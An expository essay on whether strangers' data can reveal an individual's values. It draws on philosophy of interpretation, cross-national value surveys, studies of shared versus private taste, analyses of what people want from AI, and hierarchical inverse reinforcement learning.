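The economist John Harsanyi similarly assumed that people's basic reactions are alike once we allow for differences in upbringing and constitution. He called this the similarity postulate. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, reconstructs Harsanyi's causal argument, which starts from a list, φ, of everything that influences a person's preferences, such as their genes, education, age and job. Broome accepts the first part of the argument, that anyone with the same φ will have the same preferences, so a single function, u(x; φ), gives everyone's ranking of the outcomes x.

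Harsanyi wanted to use the function to compare how well off different people are. The comparison relies on extended preferences, which are roughly preferences over situations whose description includes people's preferences. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) describes them this way. An example is preferring to be a teacher with a teacher's tastes over being a banker with a banker's. If everyone had the same extended preferences, those preferences could rank the lives of different people. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm thought we could always reach agreement by adding to the description of the options whatever makes people's preferences differ.

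Broome replies that this confuses a cause of a preference with its object. He would rather be an academic, with an academic's character, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's character, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to prefer the opposite. He knows he would care less about knowledge if he were an adviser, but he cares about it now, and his present values determine his choice. Including his job in the description of the options doesn't remove the job's influence on his preferences.

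He makes the point precisely with an example in which a person's preference between comfort, c, and excitement, e, depends on their age, t:

U = (t/100) · log c + (1 − t/100) · log e.

At 70, this person prefers 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement to the reverse. At 30, they prefer the reverse. Whenever comfort exceeds excitement, U rises with age, so it may look as if the person wants to be older. But multiplying U by 100/t gives

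V = log c + (100/t − 1) · log e,

which ranks every mixture of comfort and excitement exactly as U does at each age. If e is greater than 1, V falls with age. The two formulas represent the same preferences and the same causes, so neither the rise nor the fall reveals how the person feels about getting older. There is a separate ranking for each age and no ranking that spans the ages.

Broome's objection is serious for welfare comparisons, but it doesn't affect prediction. Either formula correctly predicts what a 70-year-old would choose. Likewise, an observer can predict Ana's choices from her own ranking, given the causes that apply to her, without knowing whether she is better off than her neighbour or whether the two would agree about whose life is preferable.

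Prediction faces a different obstacle, which is that nobody has the complete list φ. A list long enough to guarantee identical preferences would probably be too long for anyone else to match Ana on all of it. Strangers' data would then help only if the effect of each cause were regular enough to learn from people who share some of the causes with her. Broome's formula is regular in this way, since data from people of various ages would show how age changes the weights. But a universal function could exist and still be too complex to learn.

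### One act, several explanations

To learn such a function, an observer needs to know what the people in the data want. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, illustrates the difficulty with a man called Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. It is easy to extend the list:

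| What Ben believes | What Ben wants |
| --- | --- |
| The can contains anchovies | To eat anchovies |
| The can contains tuna | To eat tuna |
| The can contains anchovies, which his flatmate loves | To please his flatmate |
| The can contains anchovies, which his flatmate hates | To annoy his flatmate |

Each pair of belief and desire gives Ben a good reason to take the can. To choose between the first two pairs, the observer has to assume something about his beliefs or his desires. Most people would assume he read the label correctly and conclude that he wants anchovies.

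The assumption can be a matter of probability. Suppose that 10% of people at that shelf want anchovies, the rest want tuna, and shoppers take the wrong can 2% of the time. If Ben takes the anchovies, there is an 84% chance that he wants them. But if a friend has already told the observer that Ben hates anchovies, and this lowers the initial chance from 10% to 1%, then the chance after he takes the can is only 33%, so he probably made a mistake. De Font-Reaulx notes that computer models of how people attribute beliefs and desires to one another already use background information in this way.

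The observer can't get the 10% and the 2% just by watching other shoppers, because every purchase they make also fits several explanations. If everyone who took anchovies had wanted tuna, the sales records could look exactly the same, and adding a million more shoppers wouldn't reveal the mistake. (Researchers have since proved a formal version of this, that behaviour alone cannot separate wants from biases.) To learn what anyone wants from the records, the observer first has to assume that people usually know what they are picking up.

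Philosophers call this sort of assumption the principle of charity. Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) quotes Donald Davidson's version, in which we look for a theory that makes the other person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all by our own standards. Davidson applied the principle to desires as well as beliefs. *Finding Value in Davidson* (2020) explains that he thought an interpreter had to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings together.

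Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. One constraint is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. This alone wouldn't settle Ben's case, because every row of the table satisfies it. Lewis therefore adds a constraint of charity. It requires that Karl and we share a set of "basic intrinsic values" that would lead to roughly our desires given our beliefs, and to roughly Karl's desires given his. Lewis prefers this to a cruder version, which would attribute our own beliefs and desires to Karl wherever possible, because it allows for Karl's different life.

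Suppose Karl has a fever and wants a doctor to bleed him. The interpreter should assume that he wants to be healthy, as we do, and that someone taught him that bleeding cures fevers. Lewis says that even this version holds only approximately, because a person's training can change their basic values as well as their beliefs, as it would if Karl had learned to like raw eel.

### How much agreement does charity require?

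If charity is just a rule that interpreters have to follow, it doesn't prove that people share values, because an observer can need an assumption that is false. Lewis's claim is stronger, because he asks what makes it true that Karl wants something, rather than how anyone could find out. He holds that something counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less fits our common-sense theory of persons, which includes charity. On this view, some agreement follows from what we mean by "desire".

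This argument makes agreement partly a matter of definition. If a creature fitted the theory badly enough, Lewis would conclude that it had no desires, so it could not be a counterexample. He makes a separate, empirical claim that nearly all human beings fit the theory, which he considers so well confirmed that we take it for granted.

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denies that interpretation has to be charitable. He argues that if it did, traditional doubts about whether there is an external world, or whether other people have minds, could not arise, which he thinks is absurd. Davidson might not have minded this consequence, since he is well known for arguing against scepticism about the external world.

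Even people who accept the principle of charity can leave plenty of room for disagreement. Notes from Lander University distinguish a version that tries to interpret the other person's beliefs as true wherever possible from a "principle of humanity", which tries to make the person intelligible. An interpreter can understand that Ana walks five miles in the rain for pleasure without wanting to join her. In Ben's case, the observer mainly had to assume that he could read the label, and the observer's own feelings about anchovies were irrelevant. Once an observer trusts people's beliefs about ordinary things, their choices can reveal wants that the observer doesn't share.

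In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis gives other people an even larger role. He says that his original problem was too individualistic. What Karl wants depends on the scheme of interpretation that works best for Karl's kind, even if a different scheme would fit Karl himself better. Lewis compares him to a faulty pocket calculator. A certain electrical state means that a particular number is in register 17 because of the effects that state usually has in calculators of that model. A defective calculator in that state still has the number in register 17, even if the state doesn't have those effects there. Similarly, Karl might want fame even though the best interpretation of him in isolation would not include that desire.

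This relies on the population more heavily than statistical pooling does, where other people's answers are only evidence about Ana's values and don't determine them. But it still doesn't show that people want the same things. Calculators of the same model use the same code to store numbers, but the numbers can be completely different. Similarly, one scheme of interpretation could apply to everybody and assign a love of exercise to Ana and a hatred of it to her neighbour.

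Lewis also allows that human brains might differ so much that the relevant kind would contain only Karl, though he doesn't think we should start from that assumption. When it's unclear which broader or narrower kind Karl belongs to, Lewis accepts that what Karl wants may be indeterminate. Statisticians face a similar choice when they decide whose average to use for Ana.

The principle of charity may therefore rule out the possibility that people's wants are mostly unintelligible to one another. It doesn't show how much values vary from person to person, and that variation determines how useful strangers' data are.

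### Inferring one value from another

De Font-Reaulx thinks an observer can learn more about a person's values by using the connections among them. Any record of behaviour leaves out some values because the person has never had a chance to act on them. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had an opportunity to show it. Population data can fill some of these gaps, and he mentions that Spotify successfully predicts whether people will like bands they have never heard. He argues that population data fails when a situation is too personal to have good precedents, or when nobody has faced it before.

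Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either. The cousin presumably cares about health and bodily integrity, and a scorpion threatens both. People want many things as means to other things, so an observer who knows some of their values can work out others.

De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for this. The value of an outcome o to a person is

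V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over further outcomes x,

where r(o) is what o is worth for its own sake. The simple version of his impact term rearranges to

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] · [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)],

where P is the person's own estimate of the probabilities. In words, the impact is how much the person cares about x, multiplied by how much difference they think o makes to its chances.

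He applies the idea to Miriam, who is deciding whether to get a flu vaccine. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 10 to her, she thinks the vaccine raises her chance of avoiding it from 90% to 96%, and the injection itself is worth −0.2. The vaccination is then worth 10 × 0.06 − 0.2 = 0.4, so she gets it. If she thought the vaccine did nothing, the vaccination would be worth −0.2 and she would refuse it, even though she would dislike flu just as much. Two people can therefore have the same basic values but opposite preferences about a vaccine.

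An observer who sees Miriam get vaccinated can also reason backwards to infer that she doesn't want flu, and then predict that she would keep away from a sneezing colleague. De Font-Reaulx complains that an observer using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might instead conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. A utility function can represent that she values both vaccination and staying free of flu, but not that she values vaccination because it helps her stay free of flu.

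Inferring ends from means runs into the same ambiguity as Ben's can. Miriam may have had the injection because her employer required it, or to protect an elderly relative. The observer also has to know what she believes about the vaccine, since that can reverse her preference. If someone smokes only because they falsely believe it is harmless, an AI system could help them do what they want, or what they would want if they knew better. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which it should do.

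His paper offers an argument and a formula but no experiment. He cites neuroscience as evidence that people compute expected values. This supports the general structure but doesn't show how accurately an observer could use it to predict an individual. The method should also work less well for things that people value for their own sake. His examples of what people care about include Liverpool scoring and the proof of Fermat's last theorem, and it's hard to see how knowing that someone wants to stay healthy would reveal whether they support Liverpool.

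The method relies on shared values. The prediction about Macron's cousin depends on the assumption that a stranger cares about health, and the observer bases that assumption on knowing other people. The observer can then use the connections among values to reach conclusions about scorpions, vaccines and much else.

Unlike correlations, reasoning about means and ends can at least be used in situations for which there are no data. Suppose the council plans a steep footbridge on Ana's route to work. Nobody has used it yet, so no survey can show which other values go with liking it. But we can still reason that Ana may welcome the climb if she walks for the exercise, and may resent it if she walks to save the fare.

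## How alike are people's values, across countries and within them?

Psychologists have asked hundreds of thousands of people how much they care about things like health, family and excitement. The average answers are similar in most countries. Individuals differ much more than these averages do, even within one country, and they often disagree about particular cases even when they agree in general terms.

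### Ten values in a common order

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. This definition is narrower than the technical sense, in which a dislike of anchovies counts as a value. He sorts values into ten types, derived from what he took to be universal requirements of human life, such as biological needs and cooperation.

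Schwartz's questionnaire lists 56 or 57 single values, such as "honest" and "wealth", with a short explanation of each. People rate each value as a guiding principle in their own life, from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). A person's score for a type of value is the average of their ratings for the single values in it. The benevolence score, for example, averages the ratings for helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal and responsible.

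Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared the scores of three sets of people: adults in 13 nations, about 14,000 school teachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 college students in 54. The adult samples were the most representative, though several covered only one city or region. Because nations use the rating scale differently, Schwartz and Bardi shifted each sample's scores so that they centred on 4. These are the results for the 13 adult samples:

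| Value | What it covers | Average importance | Standard deviation between nations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | 4.72 | 0.27 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 4.42 | 0.27 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | 4.42 | 0.18 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4.38 | 0.42 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | 4.19 | 0.47 |
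| Achievement | Success by social standards | 3.85 | 0.39 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 3.73 | 0.52 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 3.08 | 0.39 |
| Tradition | The customs of one's culture or religion | 2.85 | 0.55 |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | 2.35 | 0.41 |

Teachers and students ranked the ten values in nearly the same order. In 83% of all samples, the averages for the ten values correlated at least .80 with the common order. Among the 13 adult samples, the correlation ranged from .80 in Chile to .97 among white South Africans.

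The order could depend on which items Schwartz included. To check, Schwartz and Bardi repeatedly split the items for each value at random into two shorter questionnaires. The importance scores from the two halves had an average correlation of .82, after a correction for their length, so a different choice of items would probably have given a similar order.

However, a sample can correlate highly with the common order and still differ from it considerably. Benevolence and power are 2.4 points apart, while a nation's average for any one value is usually within about half a point of the international average. Almost any group that rates benevolence high and power low will therefore correlate highly with the common order. Students in the United States had a correlation of .89 with the other student samples, but they ranked universalism seventh, while students worldwide ranked it third. Their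 average was 1.7 standard deviations below the international average for universalism and 1.7 above it for achievement. Teachers in Singapore also had a correlation of .89 with teachers elsewhere, but their average for self-direction was 1.5 standard deviations below the norm.

Africa was the main exception to the common order. For students in six African nations, the average correlation with this order was .73, and the lowest was .57, in Uganda. In every black African sample, people on average put conformity first and gave unusually little importance to self-direction, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that conformity matters more in large, crowded households, where many people must coordinate and have little privacy. Poor data may explain part of the difference, since people in some of these samples, including those from Uganda, Nigeria and Fiji, did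 not clearly distinguish several of the ten values. Schwartz and Bardi still thought the answers were reliable enough to show a second, consistent order.

### Why averages can agree when people don't

These correlations compare the average person in one sample with the average person elsewhere. We can learn little from them about whether two individuals agree, because averaging removes most of what is distinctive about each person.

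*Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* shows that the average ratings of two groups can agree closely even when individuals agree much less. Participants rated the beauty of a standard set of images. When the researchers randomly split the participants into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at .976. But the average correlation between two participants' ratings was only .40, and a few people's ratings hardly correlated with anyone else's.

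The arithmetic behind this is simple. If the ratings of two people from a population typically correlate at r, the average ratings of two groups of n people from that population should correlate at about

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, gives the example of 80 people whose ratings correlate with one another at only .10. Their average rating would still correlate at .90 with the average from another 80 such people. He argues that researchers on facial attractiveness misread figures like the .90 as evidence that people share a taste, when such figures show only that the averages are reliable.

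Most of Schwartz and Bardi's samples contained between 180 and 300 people. If any two people's values correlated at only .05 on average, the averages of two groups of 200 would still correlate at .91. People's values probably agree more than that, but we can't work out how much more from a high correlation between national averages. Schwartz and Bardi write that the importance of values varies a great deal within groups.

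The common order is therefore a reasonable first guess about Ana's values, but the more individuals differ from it, the less reliable that guess is.

### How much of the variation lies between countries?

The usual measure is the intraclass correlation. If B is the variance between countries' averages and W is the variance among people within a country, it equals

B / (B + W).

At 0, every country has the same average. At 1, everyone in a country gives the same answer, so all the differences are between countries.

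In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) studied how much values differ between countries and how much people in the same country agree on them. They used three data sets, with about 169,000 responses in total, that each measured values in a different way: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and representative samples from 62 countries in the World Values Survey. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries and concluded that strong claims that culture determines values are wrong. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence.

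Conformity was the only value for which the answers looked as if each country might have a shared view of its own. This fits the African samples, where conformity also departed most clearly from the common order.

A later study covers far more than Schwartz's ten values. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, calculated intraclass correlations for 243 questions in the World Values Survey, which 87,882 people in 59 countries had answered. They also analysed a larger set of 147,260 people in 88 countries, but it shares only 139 of the questions and contains proportionally more Europeans. Twenty people with university degrees sorted the questions into domains. In the smaller data set, the average share of variation between countries was:

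| Domain | Share between countries |
| --- | --- |
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Migration | 17% |
| The economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

Palikot and colleagues also used the survey's own categories. Social capital (which includes trust and social ties) and views of other groups varied by more than 15% between countries, as religion did. The qualities people want in children varied by less than 10%. The importance of religion depended heavily on the country, and the importance of family hardly did.

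The pattern was almost the same when the researchers grouped people by town, region or broad cultural zone. It changed more when they used a different set of countries, and the results from the two data sets correlated at only .60. The order of the domains therefore depends partly on which countries the survey covers.

### What a small share between countries means

A figure such as 9% for science means that the other 91% of the variation is among people in the same country. Some of that is noise in their answers, but the rest is real disagreement, so the low figure doesn't show that people around the world think much the same about science. Palikot and colleagues point out that no question in their analysis varied more between countries than within them. Even on sexuality, where countries differ most, over two-thirds of the variation is within countries.

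The intraclass correlation also can't show how much people differ, because it is a share and not an amount. Imagine two questions on a ten-point scale:

- On the first, B is 0.02 and W is 0.18, so two people typically differ by about 0.6 points.
- On the second, B is 0.8 and W is 7.2, so two people typically differ by 4 points.

The intraclass correlation is 10% in both cases. Strangers' answers to the first question would predict Ana's answer very well, wherever the strangers lived, but their answers to the second would predict hers poorly even if they all came from her town.

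We can work out what this implies for using nationality as a prior. Suppose the answers to a question have a variance of 100, of which 10 lies between countries. Suppose also that half of the other 90 is noise, so people's true values have a variance of 10 + 45 = 55. An observer who knows only the world average has an expected squared error of 55 in guessing Ana's true value. Learning her nationality removes the 10 and leaves 45. One answer from Ana, combined with the world average by partial pooling, leaves 55 × 45/100, or about 25. The second column repeats the calculation with a share of 31%, the figure for sexuality:

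| What the observer knows about Ana | Error if 10% lies between countries | Error if 31% lies between countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| Her nationality | 45.0 | 34.5 |
| One answer from her | 24.8 | 22.6 |
| Both | 22.5 | 17.3 |

Nationality is worth using in both cases, especially before Ana has said anything. For a question about sexuality, it cuts the error almost in half. But a single answer from her is more informative than her passport, and once the observer has that answer, nationality reduces the remaining error by only 9% in the first case and 24% in the second. (If more of the variation were noise, her answer would be worth less and nationality more.)

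Other facts about a person can matter as much as nationality. In Schwartz and Bardi's data, students rated stimulation 0.51 points higher than teachers did, while the standard deviation between nations was about 0.4 or less. Knowing whether someone is a student or a schoolteacher may therefore help more in predicting how much they want excitement than knowing which country they live in. Nearly all the teachers were older than the students, so this may be mostly a difference in age.

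### Values that go together in one country and not in another

Countries with similar average values may also differ in how those values correlate, so a correlation found elsewhere may not help an observer infer one of Ana's values from another.

Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, measured these correlations in 376 samples from 104 countries. They combined Schwartz's ten values into four broader ones:

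- openness to change, made up of self-direction, stimulation and hedonism;
- conservation, made up of security, conformity and tradition;
- self-enhancement, made up of achievement and power;
- self-transcendence, made up of benevolence and universalism.

Some of the connections held in every sample. People who gave more importance to openness gave less to conservation, and people who gave more to self-enhancement gave less to self-transcendence. An observer could therefore learn either pattern from almost any country's data.

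Other correlations changed direction between countries. The correlation between openness and self-enhancement ranged from −.36 to .60, and the one between conservation and self-transcendence from −.45 to .55. In one round of the European Social Survey, the first was positive in 14 of 29 countries and the second in 20. *Relations between values vary with economic development* (2018), a summary of the study, reports that openness and self-enhancement have a strong positive correlation in Slovakia but a negative one in France.

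Suppose Ana is one standard deviation above her country's average on openness. The best guess for her self-enhancement would be 0.6 standard deviations above average using the highest correlation that Rudnev and colleagues found, and 0.36 below average using the lowest. If the observer learned the correlation in a country where it is different from that in Ana's, using it could be less accurate than guessing the average.

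The signs of these correlations depend partly on a choice in the analysis. Rudnev and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating from that person's scores, to correct for some people rating everything as important. The scores then measure relative priorities, so when one goes up, another has to come down. If four scores vary equally and must add up to zero, the correlations among them average −1/3 whatever people value. Without the subtraction, almost all the correlations were positive, even between values that Schwartz considers opposed.

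That is a reason not to read much into a weak negative correlation, but it doesn't explain why countries differ. In richer countries, neighbouring values, such as openness and self-enhancement, tended to be more independent of each other, and national income alone accounted for up to 40% of the variation in the correlations. The link with income remained when Rudnev and colleagues analysed the scores without the subtraction. They suggest that people who can easily meet their basic needs have room for more varied combinations of values.

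Countries' values also change over time. Palikot and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Jackson and Medvedev found that values emphasizing tolerance and self-expression have diverged around the world, particularly between rich Western countries and the rest. Countries within the same region have become more alike. A prior learned from worldwide data may therefore go out of date, and data from neighbouring countries may increasingly be a better guide than data from distant ones.

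### Common moral rules and different verdicts

Surveys mostly reach people in large, modern states. In 2016 the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett and his colleagues compared moral judgments in two Western communities and eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders. They asked people how bad various wrongs were when done on purpose, by accident or for an understandable reason. People in every society gave some weight to intentions or circumstances, but how much weight they gave, and for which kinds of wrong, varied widely.

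Other evidence suggests that moral rules are very similar across societies. In 2019 another anthropologist, Oliver Scott Curry, and two colleagues searched written accounts of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperation, among them helping relatives, returning favours, being brave and respecting other people's property. In all but one of the 962 cases they found, the behaviour was considered good. The study shows that societies almost never regard such behaviour as bad, but it can't show that all seven rules are universal, because the accounts didn't cover every kind of cooperation in every society.

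The two studies measured different things, so both can be right. People everywhere may think it is good to respect property and still disagree about how to judge a man who takes someone else's bag by mistake. Two societies may both praise courage and loyalty but rank them differently when a person can't show both.

### How much of a person's taste is their own?

To predict Ana's judgments, we need to know how much of her judgment she shares with other people. Her ratings might correlate weakly with someone else's because she has unusual tastes, or because she shares the other person's tastes but answers inconsistently. To tell which, researchers ask each person to rate the same things more than once.

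Suppose people on average give one face a 4 and another a 6. If Ana gives the first a 6 and the second a 4 both times she sees them, the difference from the average is her private taste. If she reverses herself the second time, it is probably noise. Hönekopp uses this idea to define a "beholder index":

private variance / (private variance + shared variance).

Here shared variance measures how much the faces' average ratings differ, and private variance measures how much individuals repeatedly depart from those averages. An index of 0 would mean that everybody has the same taste, and an index of 1 would mean that people have no taste in common.

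Someone who gives low ratings to every face may just use the scale harshly, or may really find people less attractive than others do. Hönekopp couldn't tell which, so he calculated the index under each assumption. In three experiments with varied faces and raters, private taste had about as much influence as shared taste.

With an index of one half, even if the observer knew every face's average rating exactly, those averages would account for only half of the stable variation in a typical person's ratings. Their correlation with that person's true taste would be √0.5, or about .71. Collecting more strangers' ratings couldn't raise that correlation, although using ratings from strangers with tastes like Ana's might.

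The limit depends on what people are judging. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the same method to abstract art and found that personal taste was particularly strong. By contrast, *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports that when people rated the gender of unfamiliar faces, two raters' answers correlated at .79, nearly as high as the .87 between one rater's first and second answers. For how dominant a face looked, the figures were .37 and .62. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough estimate of how much of people's stable judgments is shared, which is about 90% for gender and 60% for dominance.

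Gender and dominance are judgments about what a face is like, whereas attractiveness is closer to a preference. Researchers have since separated shared from individual taste in several other areas. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* lists studies of architecture, dance, voices and technical writing.

People also differ in how they judge particular moral cases. In one experiment in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, participants judged a man's act that would cause harm only if enough other people did the same. The researchers varied how many others wanted to do it. Of the participants, 55% found the act acceptable every time and 18% found it unacceptable every time. The other 27% changed their answer depending on that number, and mostly became less approving at the point where harm would follow if everyone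 interested went ahead.

Averaging these answers would make it seem that people mildly approve of what John does, with some concern about the numbers, but few individuals may hold that view. On a question like this, the observer should therefore first work out which group Ana belongs to.

*Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* describes a case where people agree more. Participants watched one person decide how much money to give another, and knew how much the other had given in the previous round. Almost everyone called it bad to give less than the other person had. Most approved of giving at least $2 more, but 18% considered it morally wrong. Differences over these generous offers accounted for 76% of the variation between participants, and differences over how harshly to judge stingy offers accounted for another 10%. The observer could therefore use a stranger's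 judgements to predict Ana's view of stingy offers much better than her view of generous ones, even though both views are about fairness in the same game.

### The same word for different wants

People can also endorse the same value and mean different things by it. The 1,500 participants in PRISM, the collection of people's judgements of AI replies, wrote answers to a question about how an AI language model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed these answers in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*. One of the researchers read every answer and recorded which values it mentioned.

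Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%. The next, a category that combined helpfulness, friendship and love, reached only 23%. But people who explained what they meant by truth had different ideas:

- some wanted the facts from all sides so that they could form their own opinions;
- some wanted claims backed by reliable sources or the consensus of experts;
- a smaller group wanted scientific or fact-checked information;
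- some wanted knowledge even when it was unpopular or politically incorrect.

A single answer could usually satisfy all four groups, but it might not on a disputed question. For example, an answer that reports only what experts agree on would please the second group but could strike the fourth as censorship. Most people who asked for truth used only words such as "factual" or "accurate", so we don't know how they would have divided among the groups.

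People openly disagreed about some other features. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether an AI system should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't and the rest had mixed feelings. Some people also asked for safety restrictions, while others rejected them as censorship.

These percentages are uncertain, partly because sorting free text into values takes some judgment. A second researcher who independently coded a tenth of the answers agreed with the first only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed especially about what counted as helpfulness and friendship, which makes the 23% less certain. People also wrote only about 40 words on average, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

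Another analysis of PRISM suggests that many did. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the same participants' direct ratings of how important various qualities were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Factual and informative responses averaged 89, with a standard deviation of 16, while helpfulness averaged 90 and creativity 70. The same people look nearly unanimous about a quality when they rate it by name but divided when they answer an open question, so an estimate of between-person variance from only one of these formats could be badly wrong.

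Chen and colleagues then tested whether these general priorities matched what people liked in practice, using the participants' ratings of 29,347 responses from 21 language models. For each quality in the survey, the researchers designed a measure that a computer could calculate from the text of a response. Participants who cared more about a quality did not give higher ratings to responses that scored well on its measure, but they tended to prefer responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality.

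One explanation is that by "informative" people mean an overall impression that no simple feature of the text captures. The computer's measures may also have been poor. More specific requests were more useful. People who asked in writing for shorter answers gave less weight to length in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more weight.

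An observer therefore needs to estimate how much people differ on each kind of question separately, and shouldn't assume that they agree on specific questions as much as on general ones. It's reasonable to assume that Ana cares about her family and thinks it wrong to give back less than she received. Her country is a useful starting point for estimating her views on religion or sex. Even a perfect average of everyone else's opinions would leave about half of her stable taste in faces unexplained, and probably more of her taste in abstract art. Agreement also varies within a single topic. Nearly everyone wants an honest doctor, so we can assume that Ana does too, but we can't infer from this whether she wants to hear her chances of survival before she asks.

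## Do pooled demonstrations and choices reveal what an individual wants?

Surveys suggest that an observer should start from what people generally want and then correct for the individual. Since about 2011, computer scientists have applied this approach to behaviour, using forms of inverse reinforcement learning that infer many reward functions together. In simulations, some of these methods need far fewer demonstrations from each individual than methods that learn about each one separately. But most tests used simulated demonstrators, and the most direct test on real people used answers to imaginary dilemmas about driverless cars.

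### Inferring a population and its members together

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, applied a hierarchical model to behaviour that unfolds over many steps. "Multitask" covers two situations with the same mathematics. One person may be pursuing several goals, or several people may be doing the same job with different preferences. In the second case, the model has four parts:

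1. **A population prior.** The observer doesn't know how reward functions vary across people, so they consider many possible populations and give each a probability.
2. **Individual reward functions.** Each demonstrator has their own reward function, drawn from the population.
3. **Policies.** A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A demonstrator's policy depends on their reward function and on how reliably they choose well. The usual exponential rule for noisy choice applies, except that an action's value includes the discounted rewards of later steps.
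4. **A posterior.** This is what the observer believes after seeing the data. The observer works out how probable the demonstrations would be under each combination of population, reward functions and policies, and shifts belief toward the combinations that make them probable.

Suppose commuters can take a river path or a road, and each takes their preferred route on 70% of mornings. An observer thinks that either 80% or 20% of people prefer the river path, and considers the two equally likely. If the observer sees Ana take the river path once and has seen nobody else, there is a 70% chance that she prefers it. If the observer has also seen ten neighbours once each, and nine took the river path, the chance rises to 90%.

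Now suppose Ana took the road. Based on her own record alone, the chance that she prefers the river is 30%, but adding the neighbours' data raises it to 61%. The observer should conclude that she probably prefers the river and took the road for some passing reason. If she takes the road a second time, the chance falls to 41%.

In realistic problems there are too many combinations to check. One of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's algorithms therefore draws candidate populations at random. From each population, it draws a reward function and a level of reliability for every demonstrator. It weights each draw by how probable the actual demonstrations would be if that draw were correct. The estimate of Ana's reward function is the weighted average of the reward functions drawn for her.

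Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found the exponential rule for choices hard to justify, so they also proposed a version without it. The observer first estimates the demonstrator's policy, then calculates how far it falls short of the best possible policy under each candidate reward function. Reward functions under which the person is doing nearly as well as possible become more probable. The observer still has to assume how close to optimal people usually are, and a wrong assumption can lead to wrong conclusions about what they want.

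All the demonstrators in the experiments were simulated. In one experiment, ten demonstrations came from one, two, five or ten reward functions, and the method's advantage over an algorithm that copied behaviour grew with the number of reward functions. In another, 20 demonstrators with different reward functions each gave one demonstration of 50 steps. The hierarchical method found better policies for them than a method that assumed they all had the same reward function. Its advantage grew with more demonstrators, while the other method slowly got worse.

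These results mainly show how much complete pooling hurts performance, and provide less evidence of how much the method gains over learning from each demonstrator alone. The researchers also drew the reward functions in the second experiment from a hierarchical population, so the data were guaranteed to satisfy the method's main assumption.

### Pulling each reward function toward the average

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this kind of Bayesian inference is intractable even in moderately sized environments. They proposed a simpler method. For each demonstrator i, it looks for the reward weights θᵢ that maximize

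log P(i's demonstrations, given θᵢ) − (λ/2) · ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²,

where θ̄ is the average of everyone's current estimated weights. The first term rewards weights that explain the person's behaviour, and the second penalizes weights that are far from the average.

This is another form of partial pooling. The penalty has the same effect as assuming that people's weights follow a normal curve around the average, with a between-person variance of 1/λ. However, Gleave and Habryka chose λ by trying 0.01, 0.1 and 1 instead of estimating the variance from the demonstrations. When demonstrations were scarce, both 0.01 and 1 gave erratic results, and 0.1 worked best.

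They tested the method on a simulated 9 × 9 grid whose squares contained dirt, grass, lava, gold or silver. The three simulated demonstrators agreed about dirt, grass and lava. One liked silver and was indifferent to gold, another liked gold and was indifferent to silver, and the third liked both. Each took a turn as the newcomer. The algorithm received 1,000 routes from each of the other two and between 1 and 100 from the newcomer. It had no information about which squares contained the same material, so it had to learn the value of every square separately.

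The method found a near-optimal policy in all five runs with two routes from the newcomer, and in the best run it needed only one. An algorithm that learned only from the newcomer's routes needed at least 50 in its best run, and after 100 routes, several of its runs still produced policies with negative total reward.

Complete pooling worked well for the newcomer who liked both metals, because a good route for someone who wants only gold or only silver is also good for someone who wants both. For the other two newcomers, complete pooling never achieved a positive total reward, and every method failed without any demonstrations from them.

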